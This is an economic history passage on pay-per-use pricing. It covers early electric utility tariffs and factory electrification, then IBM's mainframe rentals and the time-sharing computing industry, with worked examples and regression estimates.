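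The two rates differ for a customer who uses very little electricity. If the stone-cutters ran their machines for a single 15-minute trial, they would use 12.5 kilowatt-hours. They would pay $1.25 under a Wright rate and $125.63, or about $10 per kilowatt-hour, under a Hopkinson rate. A cheap trial is one of the main attractions of paying by use, and a Hopkinson rate could largely remove it.

The demand charge bills each customer for its own peak load, whenever that occurs. The usual explanation is cost. A utility can't store much electricity, so it must own enough machinery to meet its highest total load, and in Chicago interest payments made up about 70 per cent of the company's expenses. It seems fair that the customers who cause the utility's peak should pay for the machinery. But under the demand charge, a factory whose peak comes at ten in the morning pays as much as a theatre whose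 peak comes at seven on a December evening, although only the theatre adds to the load when the station is at its busiest. Watkins points out that a customer who takes power entirely off-peak requires no additional capacity. By this standard the demand charge was a mistake, and economists were puzzled that so many utilities had adopted it.

Neufeld argues that the demand charge was a deliberate form of price discrimination, not a mistake. It charged each customer according to what that customer would otherwise have paid. A factory's alternative was to generate its own power, which required a generator big enough for the factory's own peak, at whatever hour it came, and fuel in proportion to the energy used. A tariff with a demand charge followed the same pattern, billing customers for their own peak as well as for the energy they used.

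If an isolated plant costs $2.75 a month per kilowatt of capacity and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, the mill could make its own power for $177.50 a month and the shop for $287.50. Both bills in the table are slightly lower. A utility that charged a single price per kilowatt-hour would have to set it below 5.92 cents to keep the mill, and would collect less than $355 from the two customers together, compared with $450 with the demand charge.

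The dates support Neufeld's account of how the demand charge spread. The charge first became widespread between 1905 and 1915, when isolated plants were the main source of industry's electricity and utilities were competing hard to replace them. Utilities had already been practising a cruder form of price discrimination. Chicago Edison's salesmen, for example, sometimes offered secret low rates to customers who might otherwise have installed generators. State regulation was also spreading, and 33 states had commissions by 1915. With a published formula, utilities could openly charge customers different rates, as they had previously done through secret contracts.

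The cost explanation fits the 1890s better. A government survey of 1897–98 found that lighting brought in almost nine tenths of the income that power companies reported. When nearly all customers want light on the same dark evenings, each customer's peak is a reasonable measure of their share of the station's peak. Insull also had a financial interest in the patents, which gave him another reason to promote Wright's system.

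If Neufeld is right, many factories gained little by paying for power by use instead of generating their own. The main exceptions were firms that were too small to run their own generating plant efficiently or could not raise the money for one.

### Loaned motors and old generators

Some utilities also spared their customers the cost of buying motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge. This came close to pure pay-per-use, since the customer had no equipment to buy. Sarah Sheridan, the head of the company's sales department, used engineers to sell a complete service for driving machinery. In Chicago, Insull's salesmen offered to design motors for particular jobs and to plan how a customer's workshop should be reorganised. Devine reports that in some cases demand grew mainly because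 of small manufacturers who were putting up new premises and could not have afforded their own power plants.

Firms that already had generators were much harder for utilities to win as customers. Suppose that electricity from an isolated plant costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour: 1 cent for the machinery, 1.2 cents for coal and 0.8 cents for labour and repairs. A utility offers power at 2.4 cents. A firm planning a new factory should accept, but a firm that already has the plant counts only the running cost of 2 cents and goes on generating. David and Wright argue that electrification was slow before the 1920s mainly because it rarely paid to replace a plant that still worked.

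Heating made the old plant look even cheaper. Most factories needed a boiler in winter anyway, and Platt found that managers usually charged its fuel to the heating account and thought of power as almost free. Platt calls this an illusion, but it was partly true, because a boiler already running for heat can also drive an engine with a little extra coal. Insull responded by setting up a company that piped steam heat to buildings in central Chicago, so that their owners would not need boilers.

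Managers also had little reason to study the question closely. According to Devine, energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of most goods. At the top of that range, a firm that cut its energy bill by a fifth would have lowered its total costs by 0.6 per cent, and it might have had to scrap a working engine and rewire the factory to do so.

The First World War gave manufacturers with their own generators a reason to buy power instead. Coal became scarce and expensive in 1917, and in January 1918 the federal government closed most industry east of the Mississippi for five days to save fuel and clear the railways. It also gave utilities priority over private firms in coal deliveries. Utilities also needed less coal to produce the same amount of electricity. Platt estimates that Chicago's central stations used about 2.5 pounds per kilowatt-hour, while private plants used 8 or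 9. Devine's estimates for machinery at full load imply a smaller gap, with utilities delivering somewhat less than twice as much electricity from each pound.

Even the smaller gap could change a firm's decision. If the price of coal doubles in the example above, the running cost of the isolated plant rises from 2 cents to 3.2. If the utility burns half as much coal per unit and passes on the whole increase, its price rises from 2.4 cents to 3. The owner would now save money by shutting down a working generator and buying power.

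### The meter and the price

Chicago's records help to separate the effect of metering from the effect of price, because metering came before the large price cuts. The Chicago Edison Company sold metered electricity from 1887, at about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for lighting, and introduced the Wright rate and large price cuts in 1898. Yet firms and building owners installed 73 new isolated plants in 1898 and an average of 108 a year from 1899 to 1903. The number fell only after the first big turbine began running, to 36 in 1906 and 17 in 1910. Some of the decline may have occurred because the most likely buyers already had generators, but the timing suggests that cheaper supply did more than metering to discourage new plants.

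Pay-per-use pricing did much less to persuade firms that already owned generators. In 1914, after 27 years of metered sales and a decade of turbines, Insull's company supplied only 17 per cent of the power that drove Chicago's industry. It had about 2,000 industrial power customers, while the city had more than 10,000 manufacturing firms. That number is disappointing because small firms should have gained most from paying by use, although it may omit tenants whose landlords bought the current. Change was rapid after the coal shortage. The company supplied about 45 per cent of the city's demand for power in 1922, and in 1926 Insull put the share supplied by central stations at 87 per cent.

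The national figures are consistent with this. Purchased electricity drove 9 per cent of factory capacity in 1909, more than twenty years after central stations began to sell power for motors. Even if all those factories bought power only because they could pay by use, pay-per-use pricing alone had done little to spread adoption. The share rose by 41 percentage points, to 50 per cent, over the next twenty years, as power became cheaper, coal supplies became less reliable and firms built new factories where they had no existing investment in engines.

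The payment method still mattered to the later growth. A flat monthly charge would also have given customers the benefit of a turbine without buying one, but the meter let them start small and increase their use without a new contract or machine. Swift and Company, a Chicago meat packer, gave up its own power plant in 1917. Over the next eight years, as the firm turned to electric refrigeration, its purchases rose from 750,000 kilowatt-hours a year to more than 41 million.

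## Why factories took decades to gain from electric power

Many factories that switched to electricity in the 1890s replaced a steam engine with a large motor and changed little else. The big rise in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had spread small motors through their buildings and rearranged the machines.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, the main shafts, usually three inches thick, hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts also ran between storeys through holes in the ceiling, which could let fire spread. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. When the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole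 room or even the whole factory.

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, and the early motors turned the existing line shafts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way, with the belts and layout unchanged. Devine explains that the mill's owners wanted cheap water power from a dam upriver, and that electricity was an easy way to bring it to the building.

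In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to adopt group drive, in which each group of machines has its own motor and a short shaft. One workshop could then stop while the others carried on. This saved a good deal of power, because even the busiest tools stood idle for about a quarter of working hours. Manufacturers could also put departments in separate wings, which was difficult when every belt led back to one main shaft. But turning the shafts still used much of the power. In a test reported in 1895, seven lathes and a grindstone shared a motor, and the shafting took between 56 and 88 per cent of the power, depending on how many tools were running.

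Unit drive gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. The US Government Printing Office was running presses this way by 1899. Its presses used 0.485 watt-hours per impression under unit drive, whether 13 or five were running. Group drive had used 0.553 watt-hours with 13 presses running, so unit drive saved 12 per cent. With only five running, group drive had used more than 0.83 watt-hours, so the saving was over 40 per cent.

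Most engineers in the 1890s advised against giving each machine its own motor, known as unit drive, for all but the largest machines. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load. In group drive, where several machines shared a motor, that motor could be smaller than the separate motors combined because the machines rarely all worked hard at once. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had always built to be driven by a belt. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products. Group drive still had defenders in 1926, and Devine concludes that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War.

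### Why layout mattered more than energy

Energy was such a small part of production cost that even a large saving in power made little difference to a manufacturer. Moving materials around the factory cost far more. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that this work took over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

Unit drive let manufacturers arrange machines in the order the work needed them, whereas with line shafts a half-finished part often had to travel back and forth between machines. Cranes could pass overhead where the shafts had been and lift heavy pieces in and out of machines, and workers could carry portable tools to pieces too large to move. Belts no longer slipped, so machines ran at a steadier speed. David and Wright add that new factories could spread out on a single storey, with lighter walls, because the building no longer had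 to support the shafting.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, said that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. For example, a factory might spend $100 on a batch of goods: $50 on materials, $2 on energy and $48 on wages, machines and buildings. Halving its energy use would save $1. If the same workers and machines produced 20 per cent more, the $48 would fall to $40 a batch, saving $8. Most reports of these gains came from engineers who favoured electric drive, so the figures may be too high. The Printing Office's chief electrician reported a 15 per cent increase there.

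None of these gains depended on who generated the electricity, because a motor ran equally well on purchased current and on current from the factory's own generators.

### David's argument about the dynamo

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David replied in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). He argued that electricity had also spread for decades before it raised productivity much, so the disappointing productivity figures did not prove that computers were useless.

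*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) generalises the argument. A general-purpose technology needs new buildings and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind. People typically take decades to develop all of these, and waste some of their effort on approaches that fail. The delay is therefore mostly real, although David accepts that statistics miss some of the gains during the transition, as in the productivity J-curve.

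Old factories caused much of the delay. As with an old generator, replacing a factory made financial sense for its owner only if the total cost of the new one was lower than the cost of running the old one.

If few owners gain by replacing a factory early, the new electric design spreads only as fast as old factories wear out and the industry grows. Suppose that factories last 40 years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that every new one uses the electric design. In an industry that isn't growing, half of the factories will have the new design after 20 years. If capacity grows by 3 per cent a year, 72 per cent of it will be in factories with the new design by then. Cheaper electricity, or a better way of paying for it, changes these shares only if it leads owners to scrap factories early.

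Owners could also add motors to an old factory, and many did so with group drive. David and Wright point out that mixing old and new equipment often limited the gains.

### The surge of the 1920s and the price of labour

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, measure the eventual gain by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. According to Devine's figures, factories produced 64 per cent more at the end of the decade than at the start, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital.

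Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the previous decade. David and Wright argue that such a broad improvement must have had common causes, because separate inventions would have helped only some industries. Electrification is a good candidate, since industries that electrified more of their power tended to get more output from their capital, and this link grew stronger during the 1920s.

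Purchased power makes that link look a little stronger than it was. When a factory shut down its generating plant and bought electricity instead, the boilers and generators that supplied it were counted in the utility's accounts, so the factory appeared to produce as much with less capital. Devine counts this shift among the reasons for the rise in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright allow for it in their comparison of industry groups by treating purchased energy as an input.

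The other common cause was the rising cost of labour. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted this migration, and Congress then restricted it in the early 1920s. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often.

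Higher wages made a better layout more valuable. Suppose rearranging a factory costs $15,000 a year in interest and wear, and saves the work of 20 labourers. At $600 a year each, the saving is $12,000, so the change isn't worth making. If wages rise by 60 per cent, the saving is $19,200, which is more than the cost. The new layout in turn gave employers a reason to pay more for reliable staff, since a single interruption could hold up the whole flow of work.

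David and Wright don't say how much of the surge each cause explains, but they show that wages were not the only cause. If firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per worker would have risen while output per unit of capital fell, but industries that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. According to Damron, studies by David and by Gerben Bakker and colleagues attribute between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s to electrification. Even the higher estimate leaves about half the growth to other changes, such as the assembly line, although many of those also relied on electric power.

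### What happened in North Carolina's cotton mills

It is hard to tell from national totals whether the factories that electrified were the ones that gained. The census records of individual factories from these years no longer exist, so Damron used reports from North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent over the period, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 per cent.

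Electrified mills might have been better run to begin with. Damron therefore compares each mill with itself before and after it electrified, and sets the change against what happened over the same years at mills that did not switch. The equation is

y_it = α + β × Electric_it + γ_i + γ_t + ε_it

where y_it is the logarithm of, for example, output at mill i in year t, and Electric_it is 1 if the mill used electricity and 0 if it did not. The term γ_i removes any lasting feature of the mill, such as a good site, and γ_t removes anything that affected all mills in that year, such as a slump in the demand for cloth. The constant α sets the general level and ε_it is what remains unexplained. That leaves β as the change that went with electrification.

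| Outcome | Change in log points | Approximate percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 0.13 | 14% |
| Output per worker | 0.10 | 11% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.09 | 9% |
| Horsepower per worker | 0.12 | 13% |
| Spindles per worker | 0.07 | 7% |
| Number of workers | 0.02 | Too small to distinguish from zero |

The top three rows cover only 1912 to 1926, because the state did not ask mills for the value of their output before then.

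Mills that electrified gave each worker more power and more spindles, but total factor productivity, which accounts for both, still rose by about 9 per cent. The reports don't describe the layout of the mills, so Damron infers by elimination that most of the gain came from rearranging the work. Damron checked two other explanations and found no clear increase in night shifts or cloth quality.

Full conversion to electricity was associated with larger productivity gains than partial conversion. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it. For mills that combined electricity with steam or water, the difference was about 1 per cent, which could easily be chance. This is what David's argument would predict, but it is weaker evidence than the estimates in the table. Damron is comparing different mills with one another here, and the best-run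 mills may have been the ones that converted fully. A mill could also run entirely on electricity and still keep its line shafts.

Even comparing each mill with itself over time doesn't prove that electricity caused the gains. If a mill hired a better manager who then electrified it, the estimated effect of electricity would include gains from the manager's other improvements. Economists try to solve this problem with an instrument, something that led some mills to electrify but could not have affected their output in any other way. Damron considered several approaches but did not trust any of them enough to use in the main analysis. The mills that electrified had not been unusually productive beforehand, which is somewhat reassuring. The estimates are also averages over all the years after a mill switched, so they don't show how long the gains took to arrive.

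### Which factories electrified first

Larger mills were more likely to electrify than smaller ones. This is some evidence against the idea that purchased power helps small firms most, but a mill that bought its power still had to pay for motors and wiring, and a large mill could spread that cost over more cloth. Mills with steam engines also switched to electricity sooner than mills with water wheels, whose power cost very little once the wheel was in place.

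Capital seems to have mattered in other industries too. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than factories owned by individuals. Among factories in the same industry with the same capital, the gap was only 3 points. Damron thinks many southern firms could not raise the money to convert, though firms with more capital may also have had more to gain. In 1905, a utility called the Southern Power Company began investing in cotton mills to sell them electricity.

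Distance from a power plant limited which factories could buy electricity. Outside the textile industry, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to be electrified than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories between those distances were no more likely to be electrified than the farthest ones. Damron's data do not separate purchased electricity from electricity that factories generated themselves, but the pattern suggests that many factories lacked electricity because no power line had reached them.

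New mills had no old equipment to replace, and after 1915 nearly all of them opened with electricity. Only 19 of the 136 mills that entered after 1919 did not use it. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77 per cent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41 per cent in those of Massachusetts. Much of the difference is probably due to the age of the mills, since the industry was older in Massachusetts. The figures don't measure how far Massachusetts lagged in electrification, because a mill there could have run its motors on electricity it generated itself.

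Purchased power therefore shortened the first-use lag in American factories, mainly for those within reach of a power line and for new ones that no longer had to build a power plant. It may also have helped factories reorganise. In 1909 the average motor on purchased power had 8.6 horsepower, compared with 16.1 for motors on a factory's own power, so the buyers may have been closer to unit drive. But small firms and new factories were also the most likely to buy power, and they would have had smaller motors anyway. Most of the reorganisation lag remained. Central stations were already selling power when the Printing Office put separate motors on its presses in the 1890s, yet most manufacturers did not follow until the 1920s, when they were building new factories and paying much more for labour.

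## Rented mainframes and time-sharing services, 1955–1985

Most firms that used a computer in the 1950s and 1960s rented it, and their main supplier, International Business Machines (IBM), at first refused to sell its computers. From 1965 firms could also buy computing by the hour and the second over a telephone line, some forty years before cloud services revived the idea. In the 1980s computers became cheap enough for users to replace the metered service with their own machines, reversing the path of factories, which had moved from their own generators to purchased power.

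### IBM's rental contract

The IBM 1401, announced in October 1959, was small and cheap for its time, and was the first computer that large numbers of businesses adopted. The lowest rent was $2,500 a month, though Jim Strickland, in *IBM Rental Practice*, recalls that most customers paid far more, often $6,000 to $10,000. The rent covered 176 hours of use a month, or one eight-hour shift on 22 working days. IBM fitted the machines with meters and charged customers for any extra hours. Strickland and several others remember extra hours costing 40 per cent of the basic rate, but warn that their memories are unreliable.

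At that rate, a customer on the lowest rent who used all of the first 176 hours paid $14.20 an hour for them and $5.68 for each hour after that. A second full shift doubled the computing time and raised the bill by 40 per cent. A firm that needed only 50 hours a month still owed $2,500, or $50 an hour, because hourly charges applied only to use beyond 176 hours.

The meter ran only while the processor was executing instructions, and stopped while it waited for an operator or the next punched card. Some customers therefore paid less once they had a meter, and Strickland remembers only some grumbling.

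According to the Computer History Museum, customers ordered 5,200 IBM 1401s in five weeks, more than all the commercial computers then in the world. By 1965 the 1401 and its close relatives made up half of all computers, and their number peaked at 16,000 in 1967. Most customers leased them. The lowest rent was about the same as for three punched-card accounting machines and a calculator, which IBM also rented out, so a firm could replace one monthly bill with another without raising capital.

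A typical 1401 system cost $6,500 a month to rent or $500,000 to buy. A buyer therefore needed almost six and a half years to recover the price in saved rent, not counting repairs. IBM announced a replacement, the System/360, less than four years after it delivered the first 1401. Firms that rented could switch to a new machine without taking a loss on the old one.

The IBM 1401 spread much faster than earlier computers, but rental can't explain this, because IBM had rented those out too. The main differences were the 1401's price, about a tenth of a large computer's, and its fast printer, which suited office work.

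### What the 1956 consent decree changed

The US government sued IBM in January 1952, accusing it of monopolising the market for punched-card machines. One complaint was that IBM would only lease these machines. Its leases also limited how customers could use the machines and what they could attach to them, as the Justice Department's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* (1996) recounts. By 1955 IBM had the same lease-only policy for computers.

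The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order agreed to by both sides. IBM now had to offer its machines for sale as well as for rent. According to the Justice Department, the sale terms could not be substantially better for IBM than the lease terms. IBM also had to supply owners with spare parts and manuals. It could process other firms' data for a fee only through a separate subsidiary that charged enough to cover all its costs. The decree therefore made computers easier to buy, but it also made it harder for IBM to sell computing cheaply on a pay-per-use basis.

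IBM had its own reasons to prefer renting out computers over selling them. Bakula (1967), in *The "Buy vs. Lease" Controversy*, reports that IBM's managers saw the company as a service provider, much like a telephone company. Rents came in steadily, while a sale brought in all the money in one year and upset their income forecasts.

Customers were slow to use their new right to buy computers. The federal government was the world's largest computer user, but Bakula finds no noticeable change in how it acquired them until 1962–63. In 1963 its auditors calculated that buying 523 of the computers it leased or planned to lease would save about $148 million over five years, or $283,000 each. A single agency might still be right to rent if it would not need a computer long enough to justify buying it. The government as a whole faced less risk because it could move an unwanted computer to another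 agency.

Bakula gives two reasons why agencies then began to buy more. Auditors pressed them to consider buying, and the agencies got better with experience at predicting how long a computer would be useful. The second reason fits the theory of the value of waiting, in which flexibility is worth less as uncertainty shrinks.

The decree also created a new kind of supplier, leasing companies that bought IBM's computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged. *Historical Narrative The 1960s* (1980) reports that they bought at most $24 million of IBM equipment a year between 1961 and 1965, but that their total purchases had reached $2.5 billion by 1969. It is testimony from a later antitrust case and argues that IBM faced strong competition.

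Leasing companies could charge less than manufacturers because they expected computers to last longer. Suppose a computer cost $500,000. A manufacturer that wrote it off over five years would count $100,000 a year as its cost. A leasing company that wrote it off over ten years, and assumed it would still be worth a tenth of its price at the end, would count $45,000. If the computer became obsolete sooner, the leasing company took the loss, not the customer.

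In 1971 IBM responded to competition by offering a fixed-term plan with no charge for extra hours. Customers who chose it were no longer metered, but they could no longer leave at short notice.

When customers rented computers, IBM had to find the capital for them. It invested about $1.6 billion in 1966, much of it in rental machines and the factories to build them, and sold $371 million of new shares to help pay for this. It also raised its rents and cut its purchase prices by 3 per cent, partly to bring in cash by persuading more customers to buy.

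### How many users shared one computer

Renting a whole computer made little sense for an engineer who needed a few minutes of calculation a week. The usual alternative was to hand a job to a computer centre and wait for the results. *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services* (Datapro Research Corporation, 1970) put the typical wait at several hours to several days.

Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once. *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (McCarthy, 1983) defines it as an operating system that lets each user behave as though in sole control of a computer. The processor ran one person's program for a fraction of a second, saved its place and switched to the next. People spent most of their time typing and thinking, so they rarely noticed they were sharing the computer. If each user needed one second of processor time a minute, a single processor could in principle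 serve 60 people.

Time-sharing needs extra equipment in the computer, including an interrupt, which makes the processor break off when somebody types, and memory protection, which stops one person's program from overwriting another's. McCarthy thought of time-sharing around 1955 and promoted it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Researchers had systems working by 1962 and suppliers began to sell the service in 1965, a release lag of about three years. Customers dialled in from a teletypewriter, which sent and received about ten characters a second over a telephone line.

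The economic case for sharing rested on a rule that Herb Grosch proposed in 1953. Grosch's law states that computing power rises as the square of price:

C = kP²

Under Grosch's law, a computer's power rises with the square of its price for a given level of technology, so a computer that costs twice as much does four times the work, at half the cost per unit. Kenneth Knight later compared the rents and speeds of computers from 1951 to 1963 and found that the law held.

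Suppose 100 firms each rent a small computer for $1,000 a month. One computer with the same total power would rent for $1,000 × √100, or $10,000 a month, a tenth of the $100,000 the firms pay in total.

In practice, much of this saving disappeared. A time-sharing computer uses part of its capacity to manage its users, and McCarthy admits he underestimated how much. At the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009), veterans of the supplier National CSS recalled that this overhead fell from 70 per cent of the processor's time to 20 per cent. Customers also paid for more than the computer. Rick Crandall of Comshare, another supplier, said that the firm spent about a sixth of its revenue on hardware and 40 per cent on sales, marketing and support.

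These figures change the example a good deal. With an overhead of 70 per cent, the shared computer would need 3.3 times as much power and would rent for about $18,300. A supplier that charged six times the cost of its hardware would then collect $110,000 a month, which is more than the firms paid for 100 computers of their own. With an overhead of 20 per cent, it would collect only $67,000. (The firms would also need staff to run their own computers, which the example leaves out.)

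Many people nevertheless expected a "computer utility" that would supply computing as power companies supplied electricity. Western Union, the telegraph company, advertised such a service in 1966. In 1967 the industry analyst Frederic Withington suggested that shared facilities would account for perhaps 40 per cent of customers' spending on computing equipment within ten or fifteen years.

In 1966, service bureaus, which processed other firms' data for a fee, still did nearly all their business the older way, with customers physically delivering their data and collecting the results. The website History of Computer Communications gives an estimate of 800 bureaus with $650 million in revenue that year, growing by 40 per cent a year. Services that customers reached over a telephone line earned only $20 million in 1966, according to Datapro's *All About Time-Sharing and Remote Computing Services*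 (1976).

### What a shared hour bought

In the mid-1960s, *Time* reported that General Electric was offering 25 shared hours a month on its GE 265 computer for $350, or $14 an hour. Renting a whole computer normally cost $13,000 a month. Shared use would cost that much only after about 929 hours a month, and the longest month has 744, so on these prices it seems that no firm should have rented a whole computer.

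The comparison is misleading because a customer who bought an hour of time-sharing got only part of the processor's time. If 30 people were connected and overhead took 20 per cent of the processor's time, each would get 96 seconds of processor time an hour, at about 15 cents a second. A firm that rented the whole computer and kept it busy for 176 hours a month would pay about 2 cents a second. On these assumptions, renting the whole computer became cheaper than time-sharing once a firm needed more than about 25 hours of processor time a month.

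Suppliers soon charged separately for processor time. The founders of National CSS set their prices over dinner, copying GE's charge of 40 cents a second with little idea of what their own costs would be. At that price, nine hours of processor time cost as much as renting a GE 265 for a month.

A typical bill had the form

bill = ch + ps + storage

where h is the number of hours connected, c is the charge per hour, s is the number of seconds of processor time and p is the charge per second. Ross Systems, which entered the business in 1975, charged $12.50 an hour and 22 cents a second during the day. The table applies those rates to two invented customers, leaving out storage.

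| | Clerk typing in figures | Engineer running a long calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Time connected | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| Processor time | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| Connection charge | $125 | $37.50 |
| Processor charge | $22 | $440 |
| Total | $147 | $477.50 |

If the engineer ran the calculation overnight, the processor charge would fall to 13 cents a second, or $260 in all. Like power companies, time-sharing suppliers charged less at off-peak hours to sell capacity that would otherwise have stood idle.

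Storage was expensive for firms that kept large files. At a typical price of 50 cents a month for 1,000 characters, 10,000 customer records of 80 characters each cost $400 a month to store, even if nobody used them. Telephone charges could be the largest part of the bill. Customers also sometimes had to wait for somebody else to disconnect because the computer was full.

Datapro warned managers in 1970 that employees liked time-sharing terminals so much that they used them for sums they could have done more cheaply with a slide rule, and that the bills could far exceed what managers had expected. The theory of the ticking meter predicts the opposite, that customers will use a metered service too little. The employees probably overused the terminals because they did not pay for the service themselves.

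Large customers often asked for alternatives to pay-per-use pricing. Mike Humphries, formerly of the supplier Tymshare, said the company sometimes agreed to a roughly fixed price for a year when a customer complained about rising bills, though a former colleague remembered only one such case. Jeffery Stein's firm, Online Business Systems, negotiated with anyone who spent more than $5,000 a month, and some of its contracts had a flat price.

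### Forecasts and revenues

Experts consulted by *Time* predicted that time-sharing would make up at least half of a $5 billion computer business by 1970. This was far too optimistic if they meant time-sharing services, which earned an estimated $70 million in 1968 and, together with remote batch processing, $1.2 billion in 1975. Steady growth between those two figures would put 1970 revenue at about $160 million, or 6 per cent of the forecast. The experts may also have been counting computers that firms bought to run their own time-sharing, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

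Datapro's forecast did better. In December 1970 it expected revenue to grow from $70 million in 1968 to around $2 billion in 1975, about 61 per cent a year. It later reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 1975, 60 per cent of the forecast. This somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the later figure explicitly includes remote batch processing, in which customers sent whole jobs by telephone instead of working with the computer interactively. On these figures, the industry still grew by about 50 per cent a year for seven years.

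Time-sharing grew unevenly. Investors rushed into it in 1968, and a recession followed in 1969 and 1970. Of nearly 200 suppliers, almost half merged, closed or gave up time-sharing within a year. Later downturns may have helped the survivors. Chris Brook, formerly of GE's time-sharing service, recalled that revenue jumped in recessions because firms stopped computing in-house to get the cost off their books.

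Demand from businesses fell furthest short of forecasts, which had predicted that every firm would have a terminal for its payroll, billing and stock records. In 1970 Datapro estimated that business work brought in only 10 to 15 per cent of time-sharing revenue. Most of the rest came from scientists, engineers and others with calculations to do.

Datapro pointed mainly to obstacles to adoption other than the price of computer time. Small firms usually had nobody who could program and would not pay an outsider thousands of dollars to do it, and suppliers were slow to offer ready-made programs. Owners hesitated to keep confidential files on a remote computer shared with strangers. The service broke down too often for work with strict deadlines, and the terminals were too slow for large volumes of data. An engineer could type in a short program and get an answer the same afternoon, but a wholesaler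 had to reorganise its record-keeping first.

Time-sharing therefore shortened the first-use lag most for people who needed little complementary investment. It did less for small firms than the threshold model would predict. Applied Logic, a time-sharing supplier, reported that 40 per cent of its clients were among the 500 largest corporations, and many of these had their own computers.

Business use grew as suppliers added ready-made programs. Tymshare's president said scientific and engineering work had brought in 75 per cent of the company's income in the late 1960s, but commercial work brought in more than half by mid-1971. Tymshare may have shifted to commercial work earlier than its rivals, or it may have counted more kinds of work as commercial than Datapro did.

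### Did time-sharing slow the sale of computers?

If firms used time-sharing instead of getting their own computers, manufacturers should have shipped fewer machines. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2008), in *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*, tested this with figures for 1958 to 1978. Their equation is

log(N_t) = a + d₁X_t + d₂Y_t + g log(P_t) + h log(GDP_t) + w_t

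N_t is the number of computer systems shipped in year t, P_t is their inflation-adjusted average value, GDP_t is the size of the economy and w_t is what remains unexplained. X_t counts the years from the start of the series. Y_t is zero through 1964 and rises by one each year from 1965, when commercial time-sharing began. The trend growth rate is therefore d₁ before 1965 and d₁ + d₂ from 1965 on.

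| | Estimate | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trend growth, 1958–1964 (d₁) | 0.195 | 0.007 |
| Change in trend from 1965 (d₂) | −0.087 | 0.002 |
| Effect of average system value (g) | −0.425 | 0.045 |
| Effect of GDP (h) | 1.510 | 0.279 |

Trend growth fell from about 20 per cent a year to about 11 per cent. If prices and the economy did not change, shipments would rise sevenfold over ten years at the earlier rate and threefold at the later one. The low p-value for d₂ means a break this large would be very unlikely to appear by chance if the trend had stayed the same.

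Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz say that their result is consistent with time-sharing having slowed the growth of shipments but does not prove it. Their caution is justified because growth usually slows as a technology moves up its S-curve, and a gradual slowdown could look sudden in a model with a single bend in 1965. IBM also began delivering the System/360 in 1965, and leasing companies started keeping older computers in use for longer.

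Time-sharing was also too small at first to have displaced many computers. The $20 million that customers spent on remote computing in 1966 would have paid a year's rent on about 260 typical 1401s, when the 1401 family was approaching its peak of 16,000 machines. By the mid-1970s, time-sharing could have displaced many more. Even then, as with hired reapers, lower sales would not mean that the machines were used less.

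### Why customers bought their own computers

In 1970 Datapro predicted that many customers would leave time-sharing for small computers of their own, and by 1976 it reported that a significant number had done so. The minicomputer, about the size of a cabinet, was cheap enough for a single department to buy. Suppliers at the Computer History Museum's workshop said that minicomputers took away their earliest business. Mike Wyman, formerly of Interactive Data Corporation, said that departments with no need to connect to other sites bought a minicomputer and worked locally.

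Ann Hardy of Tymshare said that "Grosch's law was repealed". Once small computers were as cheap per calculation as large ones, a supplier with a large computer had no cost advantage to share with its customers, who were still paying for its salespeople and network. Weil, a former GE manager, had given a similar explanation in the antitrust case against IBM. GE had hoped that engineers would share a powerful central computer, but they ended up doing the work on small machines at their desks.

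Personal computers (PCs) then took most of the remaining time-sharing business. Nick Rawlings of National CSS argued that the decisive change was the software sold for them. Time-sharing suppliers had offered word processing and spreadsheets, but customers saw no point in paying even $5 an hour for these once they could run a program such as Lotus 1-2-3 on their own machine. If a PC and its software cost $3,000 and lasted three years (both figures are invented), they would be cheaper than a $5-an-hour connection for anyone who used them more than 200 hours a year, or about four hours a week. Extra hours on the PC were free, which encouraged people to experiment.

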